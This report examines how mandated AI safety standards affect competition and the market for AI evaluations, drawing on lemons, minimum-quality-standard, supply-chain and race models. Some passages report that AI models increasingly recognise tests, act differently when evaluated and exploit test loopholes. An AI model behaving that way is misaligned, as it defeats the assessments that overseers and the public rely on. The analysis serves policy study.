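# Effects of mandated trustworthiness standards on competition and on AI evaluation markets

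## What a mandated trustworthiness standard is and what it might change

A mandated trustworthiness standard is a legal requirement that a firm demonstrate, not just assert, that its product or practices meet a set level of safety or reliability. Such rules are familiar outside computing. In the United States, independent laboratories must test children's products, and private bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission must certify radio transmitters. The European think tank interface points out that EU law requires outside assessors for products from medical devices to machines, and argues that general-purpose AI models should be treated the same way. A few legislatures have now passed laws of this kind for AI, but it is uncertain whether they will make AI safer. A firm that faces a test can invest in safety, leave the market, or learn to pass without becoming any safer. The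 effect also depends heavily on who does the testing.

### From rule to result

Standards officials use the term "conformity assessment" for the process of checking whether a product meets a requirement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks it into steps. It starts with a written requirement. Someone gathers evidence by testing samples, inspecting an installation or auditing records. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether the product meets the requirement, and issues a statement to that effect. The checks may repeat periodically for products that stay on sale, sometimes on samples from shops. A separate body accredits the testers and certifiers by examining whether they are competent. A mandate adds a consequence for failing. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission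 backs its testing rule for children's products with civil and criminal penalties, market and import checks, and recalls.

A weakness anywhere along this chain makes the result unreliable. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. Even if every laboratory does honest work, the pot can still give someone a shock.

A standard can also be voluntary. The US ENERGY STAR label for energy efficiency relies on independent certifiers, but manufacturers can sell their products without it. The EU's AI Act combines mandatory requirements with voluntary standards. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that the act states its requirements broadly and leaves standards organisations to fill in the detail. Firms don't have to follow the resulting standards, but those that do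 get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that they meet the law. Other firms have to show that they comply.

Requirements also differ in what they specify. An outcome rule for a water pipe (Carnahan and Phelps call it a performance standard) states the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. A process rule governs how the firm works, such as how it documents its data or who signs off a release. Outcome rules can be very exact. The European Commission's specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the Covid-19 virus sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to measure and which thresholds to pass.

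AI had few such standards when Pouget and Zuhdi wrote, which they attribute to the technology. Engineers can take conventional software apart and check each component, but they can judge a machine-learning system only by testing it intensively, and those tests are a poor guide to how it will behave in new situations. AI standards therefore mostly concern governance, transparency and human control. The difference between process rules like these and outcome rules matters because developers can evade them in different ways. They can meet a process rule by improving their paperwork without changing the product, and an outcome rule by tuning the product to the test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors examine both process and outcomes, since either alone gives an incomplete assessment. However, it assumes that good processes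 lead to good outcomes, and says that proving this would need long studies across many fields.

An assessor is any person or organisation that tests, audits or certifies another firm's product or practices, but suppliers can also assess their own. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes the supplier (a first party), the buyer (a second party), an independent body with no interest in the sale (a third party) and the government. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where failure does little harm, penalties are adequate, or someone can pull bad products off the market. For AI models, interface likens relying on such declarations to letting pupils write and mark their own exam. Large customers can run their own checks, but few have the expertise, and each repeats the others' work.

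A third-party assessor is not part of the firm or its customer, but the firm often chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor an interest in winning the next contract. This creates two hazards that recur in the evidence: assessor shopping, where a firm picks the assessor most likely to pass its product, and leniency, where an assessor passes a product that should fail.

### Why a market might supply too little safety

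The economic case for a mandate rests on two market failures. One is that buyers cannot see quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price *p*. At that price, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or lower, whose average quality is *p*/2. The average car on offer is then worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same is true at every price, so nobody trades. In milder versions, only the bad cars stay on the market.

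Suppose two AI developers sell customer-service assistants to banks, and both promise that the assistant will never reveal one customer's data to another. The first has spent $5 million on attacking its own system and repairing what broke. The second has spent $100,000, mostly on marketing. The bank can't tell the two promises apart and pays the same price for either assistant, so the careful developer ends up $4.9 million worse off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market for the most capable AI systems is prone to this problem. The paper does not measure the problem, and several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures.

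Some experimental evidence supports the premise that users learn little unaided. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. People with no information about the systems guessed the share of bad ones wrongly, and their guesses did not significantly improve. Except when nine of the ten systems were bad, an accuracy label helped participants get roughly one more answer in ten right, even though some bad systems also carried a good label. Participants who could identify with certainty a good system, which was right 90% of the time, still handed over only 58% of their decisions.

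A credible certificate could restore the careful developer's premium. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Akerlof, argues that audits and certificates inform buyers because they are costly to fake. A certificate that the careless developer can buy just as cheaply therefore gives buyers no information. Hidden quality does not by itself require a mandate, since a trusted voluntary label might be enough.

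The other failure is harder to fix with information, because the person harmed is not the buyer. If the assistant leaks data, much of the loss falls on the bank's customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, which harm victims in ways the product's price does not reflect. Even a buyer who understood the risk perfectly would have little reason to pay to reduce it. Competition also discourages testing, since a developer that delays a release to test more may lose customers to one that does not.

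Lawsuits are an alternative to a safety rule, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that liability is needed where harm to outsiders is large, because disclosure is not enough. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that liability may fall short because a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may never be sued. A developer worth $50 million has no financial reason to guard against the other $950 million of a $1 billion loss. With AI, as Bengio and colleagues note, victims may also struggle to trace harm to a design choice when a developer, an application builder and a deployer all contributed to the harm. These problems are arguments for a minimum quality standard, the economists' term for a legal floor on quality, including safety. Shavell also considered knowledge and administrative costs, which can favour liability.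 A regulator that understands a technology less well than the firms do may set the floor too high or too low.

### Three questions, and what would answer them

Suppose a law requires both developers to prove that their promise is true. The careless developer can spend the money, drop the product, or find a way to pass without spending it. Its choice affects all three questions considered here.

*Does a mandate raise safety investment, and what does it do to competition?* Safety investment means the money, time and staff that a firm puts into making its product less likely to cause harm. The answer to the first question is yes only if firms under the rule invest more in safety, or their products do less harm, than similar firms outside it. The answer is no if spending stays flat, if the extra money goes on paperwork, or if careful firms cut back to the required minimum as fast as careless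 firms rise to it. Competition has to be measured separately, using measures such as the number of firms, new entrants, prices and new products. If the careless developer quits, average safety in the market goes up even though no firm has invested more in it, and the bank has one fewer supplier.

A mandated standard may encourage shortcuts, which are ways of passing or avoiding the test without the safety it is meant to show. The best evidence of shortcuts is a backcheck, an unannounced repeat of an assessor's test by someone else, that comes out worse than the original report. Results that bunch just above the pass mark are suggestive. Showing that the standard does not encourage shortcuts requires backchecks that agree with the original reports, in a sample large enough to have exposed a gap. The absence of scandal is not enough if nobody has looked. Bengio and colleagues report that AI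 models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act differently, so a system could pass a test it should fail without anyone at the firm having planned it.

A mandated standard might expand the evaluation market, meaning the trade in AI testing, auditing, certification and benchmarking services. The market counts as having grown if, after the rule, there are more assessors, trained staff or completed tests than the earlier trend would predict, and more than in places without the rule. It has not grown if firms keep the work in-house or queue for the same few assessors. Growth does not show that evaluations are good, since the added assessors may be lenient.

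### Who sells what

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so it is easier to distinguish these services by what the customer receives.

An auditor gives the customer a reasoned opinion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures a system or the organisation behind it. They want auditors to do both at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, with deep access to non-public information. They say no such auditing fully existed at the end of 2025. The closest work included a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR, a research organisation. Brundage and colleagues place such work on the lowest of their four levels of assurance.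 Kim and colleagues reserve the word "assurance" for something closer to consulting that continues throughout development and ends in recommendations.

Certifiers sell pass-or-fail judgements. In the EU, a notified body is a private organisation that a member state designates to certify products before sale. Recent American laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government approves to verify AI developers or systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) also lists alternative designs, including a single testing entity and assessors who work inside the AI companies.

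Adversarial testers, or red teams, list ways to break the system. They can adapt their attacks to the product, but Bengio and colleagues caution that results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and which tools the model can use, and that finding no flaws does not prove the risk is low. Some developers also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, whereas auditors work for clients who would prefer a clean report.

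Benchmark makers produce fixed sets of tasks that yield an overall score, which buyers can use to compare systems. The scores also inform decisions about releasing models. They stop being useful once most systems score near the maximum.

Developers already commission some outside assessments voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes these assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and bring in expertise, "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues observe that such assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A mandate could reduce this dependence by making some assessments compulsory, but developers would still choose their assessors unless the law required otherwise.

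### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Economists use models to work out what profit-seeking firms would do under stated assumptions. For example, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety investment as the amount of data in a model's safety training, *n*, and assumes that a firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data shrinks that penalty. Such a model can reveal an effect that nobody had thought of and show exactly what it depends on, but it can't show that real firms behave this way. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the result. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment, whereas weak regulation backfired in an earlier model with a different cost function and no competition between the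 firms that use the AI. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Controlled experiments establish cause because the researcher randomly assigns who faces which rule, but they simplify the world. Erlei and colleagues held prices fixed and had no human sellers, so their experiment is evidence on whether labels help users but not on whether labels make developers more careful. Experiments with working auditors or inspectors have real money at stake, but each covers only one industry in one place.

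A natural experiment compares places or products affected by a rule change with similar ones that were not. This is the best evidence on investment and entry by real firms. Its weakness is that the two groups may not be similar enough, because legislators tend to act where something has gone wrong, and such a sector might have changed even without the rule.

Records of cheating show that a shortcut is possible and often how it worked in detail. Unless they come from random backchecks, they are little help in estimating how common the shortcut is, because they include only the cases that were discovered. Counts of laboratories and certifiers show whether their numbers grew after a mandate, but not whether the mandate caused the growth or whether the new entrants were competent.

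The AI audit laws are the only direct evidence on AI mandates, and they are few and recent. The Center for Democracy & Technology judges that New York City's audit rule for hiring software was too narrow to change much, and a badly designed law is a poor test of mandates in general. Surveys of the evaluation market are more current, but they rely on firms' self-reports, and the number of "AI auditors" they count depends on which of several interchangeable terms they use.

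Most of the strong evidence therefore comes from medical devices, child care, pollution control and cars, and it applies unevenly to AI. Findings about incentives should apply fairly well, since an assessor paid by the company it assesses faces much the same temptation to be lenient in any industry. Findings about measurement apply less well. A boiler changes little in the months after it passes inspection, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

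## Economic models of how a safety floor changes firms' investment

### When buyers cannot see quality

A quality floor can restore trade in Akerlof's used-car market, where otherwise nobody trades. Suppose an inspector bars every car with a quality below 2/3. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners are willing to sell, since no car is worth more than 2 to its owner. The remaining cars have an average quality of 4/3, which makes the average car worth 2 to a buyer, so all of them sell. This produces eight-ninths of the gains from selling every car in the original market. A much higher floor does worse because it bars cars that would have sold. With a floor of 1.5, more than half of the possible gains are lost.

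The economist Leland worked this out for markets in general in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), with the licensing of professions in mind. As with the used cars, buyers know only the average quality and every seller gets the same price. Better sellers have better alternatives, so the price attracts everyone up to some cut-off quality *q* and nobody above it. A seller just above the cut-off would raise the average, and so the value of every purchase, but stays away because they could not collect that benefit. If quality is spread evenly from 0 upwards, a floor *L* raises the average from *q*/2 to (*q* + *L*)/2 at a given cut-off. Buyers will then pay more, which attracts some sellers above *q*. But the floor also excludes sellers below *L*, and people lose whatever use they had for them.

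According to a derivation on the blog Healthcare Economist, a floor helps most when buyers care a lot about differences in quality, demand does not fall much when prices rise, and extra quality is cheap to supply. The argument also depends on better sellers having more to give up. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, reversed that assumption and found that a market with hidden quality does not necessarily supply too little quality, and that licensing does not necessarily help. The reversed assumption might well describe AI if the developers with the best engineers can also build a safe product most cheaply.

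Each seller's quality is fixed in this model, so a floor can raise average safety only by changing who sells, without anyone spending more on safety. An inspector who can enforce a floor has already measured the quality that buyers could not see, and could publish it instead. A published grade for every used car would let all of them sell and recover the last ninth of the gains. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing. However, a grade would not protect people outside the sale.

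Leland also concluded that a floor set by the industry itself will probably be too high. A higher floor cuts supply and raises the price, which benefits the surviving sellers even when buyers lose more than those sellers gain. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* observes that American licensing boards often draw their members from the profession they regulate, and that professions tend to tighten entry requirements over time. Leland's warning applies to the technical standards under the EU's AI Act to the extent that developers' own staff write them. However, his conclusion considers only buyers and sellers. A floor that is too high for them taken together could still be right for a product that endangers other people.

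### When firms compete on quality

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models two firms that each choose a quality level, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. Buyers can see the quality and differ in how much they will pay for it. Without a rule, the firms choose different quality levels because similar products would lead to a price war. One firm (the leader) sells a good product to the buyers who value quality most, and the other (the laggard) sells a cheaper, worse one.

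Suppose a regulator sets a quality floor between the two firms' current levels. The laggard has to improve, which makes the products more alike and sharpens price competition. The leader already meets the standard but raises its quality anyway to set itself apart from its rival. It restores only part of the gap because each further improvement costs more than the last. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every buyer gets a better product. Ronnen adds that the case for a floor is stronger for safety products because they also benefit people who did not buy them.

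The leader may respond very little to the floor. In a simple version of the model, buyers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and the cost of quality rises with its square. If quality is scaled so that the unregulated leader chooses 100, the laggard chooses 19. A floor of 30 raises the leader's quality only to 102, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the laggard. The price per unit of quality falls by about a tenth, and the share of potential buyers who buy something rises from 79% to 81%.

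A floor of 30 lowers the leader's profit by about a fifth and the laggard's by about a third, compared with no rule. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, summarises Ronnen's theorems as showing that the laggard gains if the floor is not too high. With the costs used here, however, it gains only if the floor is barely above 19, the level it would choose without a rule. At a floor of 38, twice that level, it makes no profit.

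AI safety may not fit this model. If a bank can't see which of two assistants is safer, the leader can't use extra safety to avoid a price war, and the chain of reactions never starts. Buyers also want AI products mainly for what they can do. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) reports Kuhn's (2007) result that a floor no longer raises total welfare when buyers get a large benefit from a product whatever its quality. To apply this result to AI, "quality" would have to mean safety alone, and the assistant's usefulness would be the benefit that buyers get however safe it is.

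### Assumptions that change the result

In Ronnen's model, firms pay for quality once, however much they sell. Safety training and adversarial testing before release roughly fit this description. The costs of a human reviewer, or of a second AI model that screens every answer, grow with each sale. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies costs of this second kind. Napel and Oldehaver explain that the effect of a floor then depends on whether it narrows the quality gap between the two products. If the leader's unit costs do not rise sufficiently faster than the laggard's, the leader may widen the gap, which weakens price competition and leaves the buyers who care least about quality paying more for an improvement than it is worth to them. Even so, moderate floors raise total welfare for a wide range of cost functions.

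The kind of competition matters more. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) modelled firms that compete by choosing how much to sell, with prices adjusting afterwards. This model may suit developers whose sales depend on how much computing capacity they have booked. He found that even a mildly restrictive floor lowers total welfare. Firms that compete this way have less reason to differ in quality before the floor applies. In Napel and Oldehaver's figures, the lower-quality firm chooses a quality of about 36 if the leader's is 100, compared with 19 under price competition. The floor therefore has less of a gap to correct, and both firms lose profit, together losing more than buyers gain.

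With this change, the floor lowers welfare instead of raising it, but firms still invest more. In Napel and Oldehaver's version, both firms raise quality under the floor, although the leader adds at most about a twentieth of what the laggard adds. Welfare here means profits plus the benefit to buyers, so it leaves out harm to outsiders. A regulator worried about that harm could accept the welfare loss in return for more safety.

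Garella poses a more direct challenge with a model in which buyers prefer one brand over the other. In this model, a floor makes the leader *lower* its quality. The improved laggard takes some of the leader's customers, and a fixed investment in quality earns less when fewer customers pay for it. For each unit of quality that the floor forces the laggard to add, the leader cuts 1/(9*t* − 1) units, where *t* measures how strongly buyers are attached to their preferred brand. The leader cuts an eighth of a unit when *t* is 1 and four-fifths when *t* is 0.25, so it cuts more when attachment is weaker. For some parameter values, the average quality of what people buy falls.

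Average quality can also be the wrong measure. Garella mentions work by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero (2002) on emission standards, in which each product pollutes less but total pollution may rise because sharper competition leads people to buy more. Similarly, if an AI assistant made 20% fewer dangerous errors per conversation but a lower price led to 50% more conversations, the total number of dangerous errors would rise by 20%.

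These models mostly take the available technology as given, which leaves out innovation. Maxwell argued in *Minimum Quality Standards as a Barrier to Innovation* (1998) that floors can discourage it. Garella (2004) modeled a leader that spends on research to make quality cheaper, and found that even a floor set just below the worst product on sale, which appears to bind nobody, reduces the leader's incentive to do the research. McCannon (2018), in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, treated the outcome of innovation as uncertain and found that a floor raises the expected quality of the worse product but, under reasonable conditions, lowers that of the better one. If most future safety gains depend on techniques that nobody has invented yet, a floor's effect on the leader's innovation could matter more than its effect on the laggard.

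These models also assume that firms are honest. Panzar and Savage (2011) relax this assumption in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, where some firms with a reputation for high quality cheat when their costs jump. A higher floor could then either raise or lower the price of high-quality products, so the buyers of those products may no longer gain. Models in which firms cheat on the safety test itself, or pay the assessor who runs it, need separate treatment.

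### A floor on one part of the AI supply chain

In the models discussed so far, the firms are rivals. But in AI, one company often builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example into a tool for medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this relationship and ask which company a safety floor should apply to.

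The general-purpose developer, G, moves first and brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The specialist, D, then takes it to a final level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. The product earns revenue of *r* for each unit of final safety. G receives a share δ of the revenue and D receives the rest. Each pays for the safety it adds itself, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

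U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If r = 2, δ = 0.5 and c₀ = c₁ = 1, each unit of final safety brings each firm 1 in revenue. With no rule, D adds 0.5 to whatever level of safety it receives, because at that point the cost of a little more safety equals the extra revenue. G adds 0.5 for the same reason. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 in revenue minus 0.25 in costs, or 0.75.

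Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.8 for D and none for G. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, because G stops investing and leaves D to reach the floor by itself. G's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.8. D pays 0.64 to reach the floor and keeps 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market.

| Floor on G | Floor on D | Safety after G | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
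| none | none | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Any floor on D alone between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. Below 0.75, G earns more by investing as before, and at 1.0 or above, the floor itself keeps final safety from falling. A floor of 0.5 on G restores the original result. A floor of 1.2 on D alone produces a safer product but leaves D with no profit.

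The best outcome in the table for both safety and profit has floors of 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D. The firms could agree to these levels without regulation, but D moves last and would break the agreement. Once G has invested 0.6, D earns 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 and only 0.84 by going on to 1.2. Stopping at 1.1 leaves G with 0.74, less than it would have earned with no agreement. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device. They prove that for any fixed split in which both firms get something, some weak floor on D alone backfires, and some pair of slightly higher floors on G and D makes both firms better off.

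The worked case fixes the split δ at one half, but in the paper the firms bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. If G's share were 39%, G would earn slightly more by investing (0.628) than by doing nothing (0.624), and final safety would stay at 1.0 despite the floor of 0.8. The two firms would have good reason to agree on such a split, since together they would earn 1.48 instead of 0.96. Even with bargaining, however, a floor can lower safety. In the example that Laufer and colleagues use for their proof, with r = 1, a floor of 0.49 on D reduces final safety from 0.5 to 0.49, a fall of 2% compared with 20% in the worked case.

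Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. The floor backfired when it was just below the level the firms would have reached anyway and applied mostly to the specialist. In further examples where only D faced a floor, G invested in performance and left the safety work to D.

### Why the backfiring disappears in another model

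Weak floors do not backfire in Tsoy's model, in which one AI provider serves several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access to the AI model, adds safety data of its own, and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money, so they have their own reasons to invest in safety. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's task, so *n* examples from the provider count as only *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

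Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider's investment leaves missing. If the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5, a provider's 2,500 training examples count as 50, and the firm adds the other 50. A floor of 80 on the firms changes nothing because they would reach 100 without it. A floor of 150 makes them reach 150, and the provider does not cut its own investment in response.

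A floor on the provider makes products safer only if the provider's contribution alone exceeds the firms' target, which here takes more than 10,000 examples. If the regulator requires 3,600 examples, these count as 60, each firm adds 40 instead of 50, and the total is still 100. A smaller requirement can still save money, because the provider does once what each firm would otherwise do separately. In Tsoy's model the provider tends to invest too little, because it has to share the benefit with its customers when they negotiate the fee. A moderate floor can therefore raise the industry's total profit, which resembles the commitment effect in Laufer and colleagues' model.

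A mild floor on downstream firms is harmless in one model and harmful in the other. Tsoy points to different costs, downstream competition and the way the firms bargain, and the bargaining seems to explain most of the difference. In the earlier model, G's share of revenue is already settled when G decides what to invest. If G invests nothing, D is left with a large bill, but G still collects half of the revenue and pays none of the bill. In Tsoy's model, the parties set the fee after the provider has invested, and they divide the firm's gains from the AI model net of its costs. A provider that leaves its customers with expensive safety work therefore can't charge them as much.

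In the worked case with a floor of 0.8, G would keep investing, even with no competition downstream, if the firms evenly split what is left after D's costs instead of the revenue. If G invests nothing, revenue is 1.6 and D's cost is 0.64, which leaves 0.96, and G receives 0.48. If G invests 0.5 as before, revenue is 2.0 and D's cost is 0.25, which leaves 1.75. G then receives 0.875, or 0.625 after its own cost of 0.25.

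The downstream firm also responds differently in the two models. D adds a fixed 0.5 to whatever it gets from G, so G's work carries through in full to the final product unless a floor binds D. Tsoy's downstream firms aim for a fixed total, so they do less when the provider does more, with or without a rule.

Which model is more realistic depends on the contracts AI companies sign. A developer that trains a model and then negotiates fees with its customers is closer to Tsoy's provider. A long partnership with a revenue share agreed in advance is closer to G and D, and a regulator who expects many such partnerships would have good reason to put a floor on both sides. The models also differ on how much it matters where a legal duty falls. In an extension, Tsoy moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the downstream firms to the provider. Investment and profits stay the same, because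 the provider passes the cost on through its fees.

Strict floors have drawbacks in Tsoy's model too, because downstream firms have to buy more safety data than they consider worthwhile and may stop using the AI model. A strict enough requirement on the provider may drive it out of the market. Neither paper quantifies these risks, as neither fits its model to data from real companies. Both also assume that firms gain from extra safety, either through higher revenue or through fewer costly accidents, and that they cannot fake compliance. If customers cannot see safety and victims rarely sue, *r* in the worked case is close to zero. Neither firm would then invest anything without a rule, so a mild floor would have no voluntary investment to displace, though it might drive D out of the market.

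### Who gains from a costly standard

A standard that costs a firm money can still increase its profits if it costs competitors more per customer. Salop and Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a mandatory audit costs $1 million a year, whatever the developer's size. A developer with 500 bank customers pays $2,000 per customer, and one with ten pays $100,000. If the small developer leaves the market and the large one can then charge each bank $5,000 more a year, the large one takes in an extra $2.5 million, or $1.5 million after paying for the audit.

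The simple version of Ronnen's model has the same implication even without an audit fee. A floor of 30 cuts the leader's profit by about a fifth. Slightly above 38, the laggard leaves, and if nobody replaces it, the leader has a monopoly and earns 28% more than it did with no floor. The leader therefore has reason to oppose a moderate floor and lobby for a severe one. As a monopolist, it lowers its quality from 100 to just under 99, because it no longer has a rival to stay ahead of. It also raises its price, and the share of potential buyers who buy falls from 79% to half.

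A severe floor does not always benefit the leading firm so much. In Garella's model, the floor that drives out the less efficient firm is higher than the quality the leader would choose for itself. If *t* is 1 and the rival's quality costs twice as much, the leader would have to raise its own quality by about 40% to gain a monopoly. A government can also shut firms out without any lobbying. *Market Access and Minimum Quality Standards* (Hernán and Kujal, 2004) finds that if a country imports both high-quality and low-quality versions of a product, the floor that maximises its own welfare admits only the high-quality producer.

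Leading firms can also benefit from a weaker standard. In the model in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), a quality floor improves both products but reduces the industry's profits. If the leader can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. A frontier developer that publishes its own safety policy shortly before a legislature votes might be trying to get a weaker standard this way, even if it has other motives too.

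A large developer's call for regulation is hard to interpret. The developer may want to burden its smaller competitors, but Laufer and colleagues suggest a more innocent motive, that firms along a supply chain want a rule that holds their partners to a bargain. The details of the request are more informative. A firm that wants its partners to commit needs safety floors on both sides of the contract and gains nothing from driving those partners out of business. If it wanted fewer competitors, it would prefer requirements that cost the same whatever a developer's size, and would fight exemptions for small developers.

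## Models of shortcuts by developers and by the assessors they pay

### When a shortcut pays

A firm that has to pass a safety test can save money by skipping the safety work the test is meant to check. Skipping is profitable when the saving is larger than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the saving is $10 million, the penalty is $40 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $4 million and the firm gains $6 million on average. To deter the firm, the chance of detection has to be above 25%, which is the saving divided by the penalty.

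To reach 25%, the test has to cover the fault, the assessor has to run the test properly and report the result honestly, and the authority has to act on the report. Even if each of these four things happens 70% of the time, the overall chance is only 24%, and the firm cheats. For AI, the test is becoming less likely to cover the fault, because models recognise tests more often and, as Bengio and colleagues add, exploit loopholes in them.

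A prize for being first makes shortcuts even harder to deter. Suppose the first developer to release a product earns $100 million, and skipping the safety work raises a firm's chance of being first from 50% to 65%. The shortcut is now worth another $15 million, or $25 million in all, so the chance of detection has to exceed 62.5% to deter the firm. If skipping the work raised the chance of being first to 85%, the shortcut would be worth $45 million in all, and even certain detection would not deter the firm.

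This assumes that a firm caught cheating keeps the prize. If the authority can also take away the prize, the firm in the first case would, if caught, lose $40 million plus the $65 million it expected to win, and a detection rate of about 24% is enough. So a regulator who can block a release has much more leverage than one who can only impose a fixed fine afterwards. Making the firm do the skipped work also helps. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an AI operator has removed people's data from a trained model. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and must then remove the data properly, which lowers the model's performance.

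Raising the penalty can fail to reduce cheating if inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 2, always finds a violation if there is one, and earns the inspector 10 when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 20% of firms cheat. If a firm saves 10 by cheating and pays a penalty of 40 when caught, then in equilibrium 20% of firms cheat and inspectors check 25% of all firms. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 12.5% and leaves cheating at 20%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies this kind of game to AI models that audit one another, calls this the "paradox of penalties". A law that fixes how often inspections happen avoids the paradox, provided that inspectors actually carry them out.

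*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes a scheme to deter unsafe providers from applying. Each provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence that caps its price according to the test evidence. If the fee is 10, and a pass allows revenue of 30 while a fail allows none, only providers with a better than one in three chance of passing will apply. The scheme deters unsafe providers only if they expect to fail, so a provider that has learned to game the test will still apply.

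### Races to be first

In the deterrence condition the prize is fixed. Race models instead calculate how much safety each developer gives up when its rivals are also tempted to cut safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each of *n* teams a random capability between 0 and μ and let it choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

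Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *es* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

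| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals make the race more dangerous in every row, and knowing more about rivals' progress also tends to increase the danger. A leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay in front, but has less reason to do so if the rival's progress is hidden. This complicates mandates to publish test results, because safety scores help customers but developers might learn from capability scores exactly how close the race is.

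More rivals can make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If every team had to keep its safety at 0.9, the most capable team would still finish first and the chance of disaster would be 10%. However, a team that faked compliance could drop its own safety to zero and gain 0.9 on all its rivals.

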